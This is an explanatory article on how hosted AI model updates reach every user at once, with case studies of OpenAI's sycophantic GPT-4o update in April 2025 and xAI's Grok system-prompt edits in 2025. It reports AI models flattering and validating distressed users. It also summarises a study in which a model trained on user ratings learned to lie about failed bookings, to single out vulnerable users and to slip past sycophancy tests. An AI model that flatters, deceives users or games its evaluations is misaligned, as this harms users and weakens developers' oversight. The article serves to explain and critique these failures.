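# Single updates to deployed AI models that reach all users at once

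## How one change reaches every user of a hosted AI model

A hosted AI model runs on its maker's own servers. People reach it through a website, an app or a coding tool, and always get the version the maker is running at that moment. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all work this way. The maker can therefore change the assistant for everyone with one release, one edited instruction or one switch, and users do nothing to receive the change.

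AI companies often change a hosted model for all its users at once. Between late January and late May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed at least five changes to Instant, the fast everyday model in ChatGPT, most of them to its tone and style. A faulty change reaches users the same way as a good one and just as quickly. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users. The damage a fault does depends a good deal on which part of the system the company changed, because some parts take a day to restore and others take minutes.

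### From a message to an answer

When someone types a question into a chatbot, it goes to the operator's servers, where a program builds a much longer text around it. The program starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users usually don't see. It then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, any notes the service has saved about the user, and descriptions of tools such as web search. It also attaches settings, such as how long the model should reason before answering. Another component may choose which of several models gets the request.

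The chosen model uses its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, to compute a reply from all of this, one word fragment at a time. Filters may check the incoming question and the outgoing reply. The app then shows the reply, with any features the operator has enabled for that account.

The user writes only a small part of what goes into an answer. The operator controls the rest and can change most of it between messages.

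### The model's weights

Changing a model's weights alters it most deeply and takes the longest. For a routine update, a company repeats post-training rather than training a new model from scratch. Post-training follows a model's initial training on text and shapes how the model behaves towards users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company takes a base model and trains it on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. The company then has the model answer prompts and rates the answers with reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and combines them into one model for release. It released five major updates to GPT-4o's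 personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

Nobody can tell how a model's behavior has changed just by comparing its old and new weights, so even the developer learns what changed mainly by trying the new model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that it would like to say exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. Users may notice a new tone or find an entry in the release notes, but neither gives them a full account of the change.

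The operator has to load the new weights onto all the servers that answer requests, which takes hours. OpenAI started its April 2025 GPT-4o update on a Thursday and completed it on the Friday. Reversing an update means reloading the earlier weights, which is no quicker. OpenAI took around 24 hours to return fully to the previous GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

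Some users can refuse new weights for a while. Paying ChatGPT customers, for example, can select certain older models until OpenAI withdraws them. In May 2026 OpenAI gave 90 days' notice that it would withdraw o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, existing chats with it continued automatically on newer models. Users are even less able to refuse an update made under an unchanged model name, because the menu doesn't list the previous version.

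### The system prompt and the code that assembles it

A system prompt is ordinary text, and editing it requires no training. The servers insert it into requests as they arrive, so a new wording can take effect with the user's next message. This speed makes prompt edits useful in an emergency. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the model's flattery, and did not begin restoring the earlier weights until Monday. OpenAI also uses prompt edits for routine adjustments, as in January 2026, when it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The operator can undo an edit by restoring the old text.

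Users can see some of these texts. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model in its Claude apps. That version is used in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use versions that Anthropic keeps private. xAI posts Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the public copy can differ from the live one. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts appeared nowhere in the published history, and he criticized xAI for updating the public copy by hand. A published prompt is useful evidence about the live one, but it doesn't prove what a given user's conversation contained.

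A user cannot decline a system prompt, and the nearest substitute is to add their own instructions. ChatGPT has a field for these, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* recommends to people who dislike the default behaviour. The model then works from the user's instructions as well as the operator's system prompt.

The code around the prompt matters as much as the prompt's wording. xAI stores its prompts largely as templates, and a program fills in or leaves out passages, so two people can get different instructions from the same file. Code also determines how much of a long conversation the model receives. Anthropic changed this in March 2026 in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The servers keep a recently processed conversation in a cache, a temporary store, so that the next request needs less processing. If the user is away long enough, the stored copy expires and the servers have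 to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a step meant to reduce this work. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program would signal the servers to drop the model's older reasoning and keep only the latest block.

That step changed neither the weights nor the system prompt, but it determined what the model could take into account. Users have almost no chance of seeing such a change directly, and no setting to refuse it. Reversing it means shipping corrected code, which can be quick when the code runs on the operator's servers. Claude Code, however, is a program that people install, and Anthropic delivered its corrections in numbered versions, so such a correction presumably spreads only as fast as the installed copies update.

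### Default settings, routing, filters and features

Some of the most effective updates change a single value. A model that reasons for longer generally gives better answers, but it takes more time and uses more of the customer's allowance. Anthropic chooses a default balance between these for Claude Code and sends it with each request as an "effort" setting. Users can override the setting with a short command, but most kept the default after Anthropic lowered it from high to medium in March 2026, even when the company added notices at startup and a visible selector.

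Choosing a setting does not always protect users from changes. ChatGPT offers several levels of thinking time, such as Light, Standard and Extended. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Light and Standard on purpose and for Extended by accident. It restored Extended on 4 February, so for 25 days users who chose Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label.

Routing, the choice of which model answers, is another layer. In October 2025, OpenAI was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a model it considered better suited to them, even when the user had selected a different one. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Routing also helps manage load. From March 2026, most paying users who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that was not listed in the model menu.

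Filters are separate programs, often small models, that block or replace a message or a reply. An operator can make a filter stricter by changing a threshold, which is as quick as changing any other setting, and can undo the change by restoring the old value. The user sees a refusal and usually cannot tell whether the filter or the main model produced it.

Users notice a change most readily when it switches a whole feature on or off, because a button or function appears or disappears. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, an editing panel for text and code, from its GPT-5.5 models. Paying users could keep it only by going back to older models, and only for a limited time. Operators can also change whether a feature is on by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September 2026 introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, with the feature off by default for Enterprise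 customers. By December it was on by default in Enterprise workspaces, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The operator can reverse such a change just by switching the setting back, provided the feature's code is still in place.

### Downloaded weights

A developer's update does not automatically reach copies of a model whose weights people have downloaded. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run a model on their own machines or with a hosting company. Anyone who has the files has the whole model, so OpenAI can publish a better version and urge people to switch, but it cannot change or recall existing copies.

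People who run an open-weight model on their own machines get a bad update only if they install it, and a researcher can run the same version for years. But a fault in the original files stays in every copy until each owner replaces it, and some never will. The maker of a hosted model can spread a mistake to everyone in a day, and can also correct it that quickly. A company that hosts an open-weight model has the same power over its users, since it can swap the version or edit the prompt.

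Software developers who build on a hosted model receive some of these changes but not others. They reach the model through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another, and they write their own system prompts. Anthropic's prompt updates for the Claude apps do not apply to the API. Many developers can also use version pinning, staying on a named model version until they choose to move. With OpenAI, they can instead use the name "chat-latest", which refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, according to an August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*. A developer who uses that name gets a different model whenever OpenAI changes which model it refers to. OpenAI recommends a named model for products in regular use.

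### What "at once" means

A change reaches all users "at once" in the sense that it requires no action from them and spreads within minutes to about a day. Changes to prompts, settings and filter thresholds spread fastest, and new weights spread slowest. Engineers use the term "configuration push" for sending a change to settings or data files, rather than program code, to all running systems. The practice is older than chatbots. The faulty file that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers' computers in July 2024 went out this way.

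Developers deliberately release many updates in stages. OpenAI began bringing GPT-6 to most paid ChatGPT plans on 7 October 2026 and to the Free and Go plans the next day. Other features have been available in only one country or at one price level for weeks before reaching other users. Even when a release looks sudden, a small number of users have often already had the new version in a trial without knowing it.

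### Trials, stages and exposure

Once a new model has passed its earlier checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and how much they use the product.

In a staged rollout, the operator releases a new version to successively larger groups and checks the results before each expansion. A release that reaches paying users on one day and everyone else on the next is a staged rollout only if a bad result on the first day would lead the operator to cancel the wider release. The first small group is called the canary group, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. A staged rollout limits how many people a bad version can reach, while an A/B test helps the operator decide whether the new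 version is better. One small group can serve both purposes. In a rollback, the operator replaces a new version with an earlier one.

Exposure measures what these precautions are meant to keep small: the number of people who get a faulty version, multiplied by how long they get it. In symbols,

E = N × s × t

where N is the number of users, s the share of them that the faulty version has reached, and t the time until they are rid of it. If the share changes along the way, one works out each period separately and adds the results.

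A hypothetical service has 1 million daily users, and its operator needs two days to notice a certain fault. If everyone has the faulty version for those two days, the exposure is 2 million user-days. If only a canary group of 1% has it, the exposure is 20,000 user-days. But if the canary group's results look fine, and the operator releases to everyone and needs another two days to notice the fault, the total is 2,020,000 user-days, slightly more than with no canary group. A rollback that takes one more day and proceeds evenly adds 500,000 user-days, because on average half the users still have the faulty version during that day.

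The measure is crude because it counts a person who asked for a recipe the same as one who sought advice in a crisis. But it shows that releasing an update to a small group first helps only if somebody can detect the fault in that group. It also shows that slow rollback adds to the total, as slow detection does, though in the example a day of rollback adds half as much as a day when everyone has the fault and nobody has noticed it.

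ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI, and more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, as Mediasat reported. Over that period, a canary group of 1% would have grown from 5 million weekly users to about 12 million. Some changes reach only some users. A little over 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, so a fault in a model that only subscribers can use would reach at most roughly 8% of weekly users.

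## Testing a new version before release: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released an update to it on 24 and 25 April, after the new version had done well in the company's tests and users in a small trial had preferred its answers. But the update flattered people so heavily that by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest.

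OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May goes through its pre-release review step by step. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. These two main accounts of what happened before the release are consistent on most of the facts, but they differ on when staff tried the model by hand and how clearly those staff named the problem. Both points matter for judging the decision to release.

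### Candidate versions and a new reward signal

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that each came from a slightly different training recipe, and that the aim was to improve the model's abilities in science and coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The engineers had also been working on memory, ChatGPT's ability to use information about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI lists memory, fresher data and better use of user feedback among the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

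OpenAI added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User ratings are also free, whereas a company has to pay people to grade answers. But users often rate an answer before they can know whether its advice was good, and some reward agreement.

In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Employees told the New York Times that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

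It's unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs data was. In its first statement, on 29 April, the company described thumbs feedback as something it already used to teach its models. Three days later, it described the thumbs signal as new in this update. OpenAI may have used the same data in some other way before, but it didn't explain the difference in either statement.

An invented example shows how two changes that look safe singly can do harm together. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model in training produces one honest answer and one flattering answer. At first only the main signal counts, and the honest answer scores 0.4 higher. On the thumbs signal the flattering answer scores 0.4 higher. The engineers give the thumbs signal a weight of 0.3 and leave the main signal with 0.7, so the honest answer's lead becomes

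0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16

Now suppose the memory change helps the model tailor its praise to the user, which adds 0.2 to the flattering answer's total score. That change alone would cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2. With both changes, the lead is 0.16 − 0.2 = −0.04, so the flattering answer scores higher.

| Training set-up (invented numbers) | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.40 |
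| Thumbs signal added | 0.16 |
| Memory effect added | 0.20 |
| Both added | −0.04 |

Training makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely, so which answer scores higher matters more than by how much. An engineer who tried each change separately would see the honest answer still scoring higher and approve both. The memory effect also halves the thumbs weight at which the two answers tie, from 0.5 to 0.25.

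Real training involves many signals and a vast number of prompts, and OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy only in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect. The company evaluated the combined model before launch and could have found the interaction then, but it had no test that measured sycophancy.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted that prompt. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that his copy instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe", while the later copy instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI's post-mortem discusses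 the prompt only as part of the remedy, so how much the prompt contributed to the problem is uncertain.

### What each test measured

OpenAI's review began with offline evaluations, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model, and kept the few candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

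The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those on behavior. But an offline evaluation can only find faults that its prompts bring out and its scoring penalizes. A math test, for example, doesn't penalize a model for praising bad business plans. OpenAI admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't yet made that work part of the release process.

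This gap was strange because OpenAI's own rules forbade the behavior. Under its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, the assistant was not supposed to flatter users or agree with them all the time. The substance of its answers to factual questions was not supposed to change with the user's phrasing. One can turn that rule almost directly into a test by asking factual questions neutrally, asking them again with a mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the answers change. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to public datasets for such tests.

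The next item in OpenAI's list is hands-on checks, which the company calls "vibe checks". Experienced staff who know the Model Spec spend much time talking to each new model, and they can notice faults that nobody has written a test for. But a few people can hold only a limited number of conversations, and their impressions are hard to weigh against a percentage score.

Some of these testers reported that the new model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the model was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

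Both accounts could be literally true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't record it as a test finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had correctly diagnosed the problem before release, so the lack of a test for it is less of an excuse.

Accounts also differ on the order of events. OpenAI lists the hands-on checks before the trial on users, but in the New York Times account, the Model Behavior team gave its verdict after the trial. Testers who object after a successful trial have to argue against results their managers already know about.

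OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had some evaluations for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. For potentially frontier models, it also checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior (red teaming).

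Few of these checks apply to a user who means no harm but is mistaken. Someone who asks ChatGPT to praise a business plan isn't attacking the model, and a flattering reply contains no forbidden content. A model could therefore pass these checks and still give that person bad advice.

The last test was the A/B test on a small number of users. OpenAI judged the results by the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. A version that staff came to call HH performed best. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

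These results were only partly independent evidence for HH, because OpenAI had trained the update to earn users' approval and then measured that approval in the trial. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups should do well in such a trial whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong choice.

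### The decision, and the answers users got

After testing, OpenAI had good offline scores and a successful trial, but the testers were uneasy. It described the choice as whether to hold back an update because of subjective reports alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, and later said this was the wrong decision. Neither account names who made the decision, and the Georgetown brief lists the approval process among its open questions.

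OpenAI later said it expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't proactively announce it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did post about the release on X, writing that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users soon posted examples of the new personality. Willison highlighted one from Reddit, in which ChatGPT called a user's joke plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius. Another user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When Goldman asked for comments on an outline, ChatGPT used words like "game-changer" and praised her "great instincts".

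Other replies were more worrying. One user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to the Georgetown brief, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another person reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger.

These are users' own reports, and people share the most striking replies, so we can't tell from them how common such answers were. But OpenAI itself wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

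*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay published shortly after OpenAI's explanation, proposes giving the hands-on testers a veto to prevent a repeat. It argues that if experienced testers think a model feels off, the company should at least find out why before launching it. Managers would then have to persuade the testers that a release was safe, rather than weighing the testers' doubts against the numbers as they did in April.

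A veto has a drawback, since people who have spent years shaping one personality may dislike any new one. In this case the drawback would have been small, because OpenAI already had a working model in service and waiting would have delayed an update that the company itself considered subtle.

### Would a sycophancy test have been enough?

OpenAI's critics disagree about how deep the problem goes. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Steven Adler, who once led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that OpenAI definitely should have had tests for sycophancy, but that this was only part of the story. He also asked what such tests would have shown. He had already given Goldman one reason for doubt, which is that a developer who tries to teach a model not to flatter may instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious".

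Others object to the reward itself. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear argued that a model that learns to cheat on a score supplied by users does so by manipulating them. He considered cheating on a mathematics score tolerable, because the result is wrong mathematics.

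OpenAI had already addressed this line of criticism in its post-mortem, published six days before Adler's essay. The company still considers user feedback critical and accepts that it misread that feedback in April. On 29 April it had also promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

This answer is partly right. Users notice real faults that a developer's tests miss, and the right balance of signals can limit the effect of their taste for praise. In the invented example, a thumbs weight of 0.1 would leave the honest answer 0.12 ahead even with the memory effect. But OpenAI can choose a safe weight only if it can measure how much flattery each weight produces.

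The best evidence for the critics comes from an experiment published five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please users who were played by other language models and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those with especially good or especially bad ratings.

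The experiments covered four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talk, help with bookings, advice about a risky action, and political questions. At the start, the model behaved acceptably in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful ways to raise its ratings. In the booking task, for example, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. The simulated user disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

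In a second experiment, the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging things like drug use. The rest gave sensible feedback. The model learned to recognize the vulnerable users from details about them and encouraged harmful behavior only in their conversations. An A/B test that reports only averages over all users would hardly show this.

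Williams and colleagues then ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model.

Remedies also worked less well than the researchers expected. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior and made the models look better on the tests. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and began to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

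Unlike OpenAI, the researchers simulated their users, worked mostly with a small model, and trained on ratings until satisfaction stopped rising. OpenAI used thumbs data as one signal among several. So the study shows what training on approval can do, but not how much of it happened in GPT-4o.

When the researchers had another model judge replies to the same kinds of conversation used in training, it caught blatant cases of flattery, such as extreme political agreement and encouragement of drug use, but often missed subtler ones. A developer therefore has a better chance of finding flattery if it tests on conversations like those the model learned from, which outsiders generally can't access.

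HH's flattery was blatant, and users complained about it right away. A sycophancy test with realistic prompts would very probably have caught it. A bad score might also have persuaded managers when the testers' impressions did not. OpenAI's diagnosis seems right on this narrow point.

The critics have a stronger argument about what happens afterwards. If a company keeps choosing versions by user approval and rejects those that fail a sycophancy test, it will tend to end up with whatever flattery the test doesn't detect. Removing thumbs data from training would not fully solve this, because picking the best-liked of several candidates in an A/B test also favors flattery. GG, the version that HH replaced, is evidence for this. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and those included GG, which OpenAI had released in late March. OpenAI says the new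 thumbs signal arrived only with the April update, so that signal can't have been the sole cause.

### The changes OpenAI promised

In its two statements, OpenAI promised several changes to the way it tests and releases models:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Problems of personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could block a release even when A/B results looked good.
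- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Hands-on checks would count for more in the final decision.
- Some versions would go first to volunteers, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It also promised users more control over the model's personality.

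The first promise matters most because it reverses the rule OpenAI followed in April. Willison thought the "biggest miss" was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the hands-on checks, and OpenAI has now committed in writing to blocking launches on qualitative signals. This is still weaker than a tester's veto, because OpenAI did not specify how serious a problem must be to stop a launch or who decides when the evidence conflicts. OpenAI also did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* criticized this omission.

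### What the later system cards show

The public can check some of these promises in OpenAI's system cards, the documents that it publishes with new models to describe their safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from that August, includes a sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI used conversations representative of real ChatGPT use and gave each response a score for its level of sycophancy. On this scale, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. (The card's running text gives the first two figures in the wrong order, but its table has them right.)

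OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of the standard GPT-5 model, using a random sample of its responses. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. This filled the most important gap in OpenAI's live trial in April, which had recorded what people liked but almost nothing about whether the model was flattering them.

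The offline scores warrant more caution. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so a good score partly reflects the model learning to satisfy the scoring method. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomed the reduction in blatant flattery but warned that training against this one behavior might make it subtler and harder to notice. The figures are also OpenAI's own. A week before the card came out, Georgetown Law noted that the company hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification of them.

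OpenAI then turned to problems related to sycophancy. In October 2025 it published results for an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. It also introduced mental health tests, which cover conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance tests, which cover unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. By November both were part of the standard review before release.

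These tests address the most dangerous kind of flattery but leave out the ordinary kind, such as praising the poor business plan of someone who is neither delusional nor attached to the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contain no sycophancy score. OpenAI may well still run the test internally, but readers of those two cards can't tell whether flattery went up or down.

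The two cards also give some idea of how OpenAI decides whether a behavior problem should block a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance. The A/B test also pointed to a decline on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence, because bad responses are rare and the trial was relatively small. OpenAI released the model and wrote that it was investigating. That may have been reasonable, because the new model still did better than the August version, and a company that blocked a launch over every small decline would release very little. But OpenAI hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how large a decline would have stopped the launch.

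For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated conversations in which another model plays a difficult user and responds to the tested model's replies. The test scores every reply, so it can detect faults that develop over a long conversation. OpenAI reported that 99.2% of the model's replies complied with its policy on emotional reliance, up from 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant. For mental health, the figure fell from 100% to 98.5%.

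The model also did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in the offline tests, but the trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released it and said it would investigate the discrepancy. In April 2025, OpenAI had also released a model when a live trial gave better results than another source of evidence. But this time the trial had measured harmful responses, and OpenAI disclosed the conflicting results in the system card published on 2 March 2026.

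Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described a method that might have caught the problems with HH without exposing any users to it. The company took recent conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labeled the replies for problems. From this OpenAI estimated, for instance, that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100. This method tests a model on what people really ask, but it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new reply or how the conversation would have continued.

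OpenAI repeated the replay for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the replay method experimental and acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. HH flattered users in single replies to everyday questions, which are the material a replay covers. But the replay results in both cards concern forbidden content and deceptive behavior, and a reply that calls a bad business plan genius doesn't obviously fit either category.

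## Controlling changes to a model's instructions: Grok in 2025

OpenAI put the GPT-4o update through several rounds of tests, though its review missed the model's flattery. A company that only edits a system prompt isn't releasing a new model, so it can easily skip such tests.

xAI had to explain changes of this kind three times in 2025. People can talk to its chatbot, Grok, privately in an app or a tab on X, the social network that xAI owns. They can also tag the account @grok in a post on X and get a public reply. In February an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, and in May somebody got around the company's review. In July, @grok praised Hitler, and xAI traced the fault to old instructions that a code change had put back into use.

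### Why a few lines can change every answer

The system prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation, and post-training has made the model likely to follow the prompt's instructions. Adding a line to it can therefore change answers for every user without changing the weights.

The New York Times measured how much Grok's system prompt affects its answers. As The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, with system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" with the prompt of 16 May 2025. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the data linked the left to more violent incidents. A version of Grok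 that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

The edits had large but imprecise effects. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had complained that Grok was too "woke". By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, according to the Times results quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had shifted to the left.

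Someone who adds a line to a model's instructions usually has a particular kind of answer in mind, but the model receives the line in every conversation. "Reply like a human" may improve a reply to a football fan but do harm in a thread full of racist posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

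Prompt edits probably get less review than new models because they are easier to make and to read. A new model takes a long training run, which leaves time to plan tests, and nobody can judge it by looking at the weights. A prompt edit takes minutes, and anyone can read the new line and find it harmless. Companies also use prompt edits for urgent repairs. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Drew Breunig found many "hotfixes" in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt, short passages that Anthropic had apparently added to deal with problems discovered after release. One told Claude that Donald Trump was president, a fact too recent for its training data.

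xAI has described its own testing in some detail. Before it connects a new model to @grok, it first tests the model alone. It then tests the whole @grok system, including the prompt and the tools, against the range of people who post on X. xAI says that it tests other changes to @grok too, but the stages it describes are those for a new model. It hasn't said which tests, if any, it ran on the code change that caused trouble in July.

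The risk isn't confined to political instructions, since a line about the length of answers contributed to Claude Code's faults in 2026.

### The unauthorized edit of May 2025

xAI had a warning in February 2025. Users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, replied that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes him as saying that xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. So a single employee had been able to change what Grok told everyone, and the company had relied on its users to notice.

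At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the @grok account's prompt again. For several hours, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast got such a reply when it asked about a player's statistics. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck got one when she posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?" She told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2025) that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response. Chatbots normally vary their answers, she said, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked.

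xAI confirmed late on 15 May that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It didn't identify the person responsible or publish the text. Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee" in a reply to a user, and gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the wording of the edit. Neither reply is good evidence, because a chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions. The company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, acknowledged that somebody had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised three controls:

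- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could review every change and comment on it.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Publishing Grok's system prompts made xAI more open than most of its competitors. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Meta and DeepSeek, which let people download their models, didn't disclose the prompts for their own hosted services either.

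But a published prompt shows only one way a company can steer a model. After the February edit, xAI said it had restored the old instructions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The company may have adjusted the model in some other way. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

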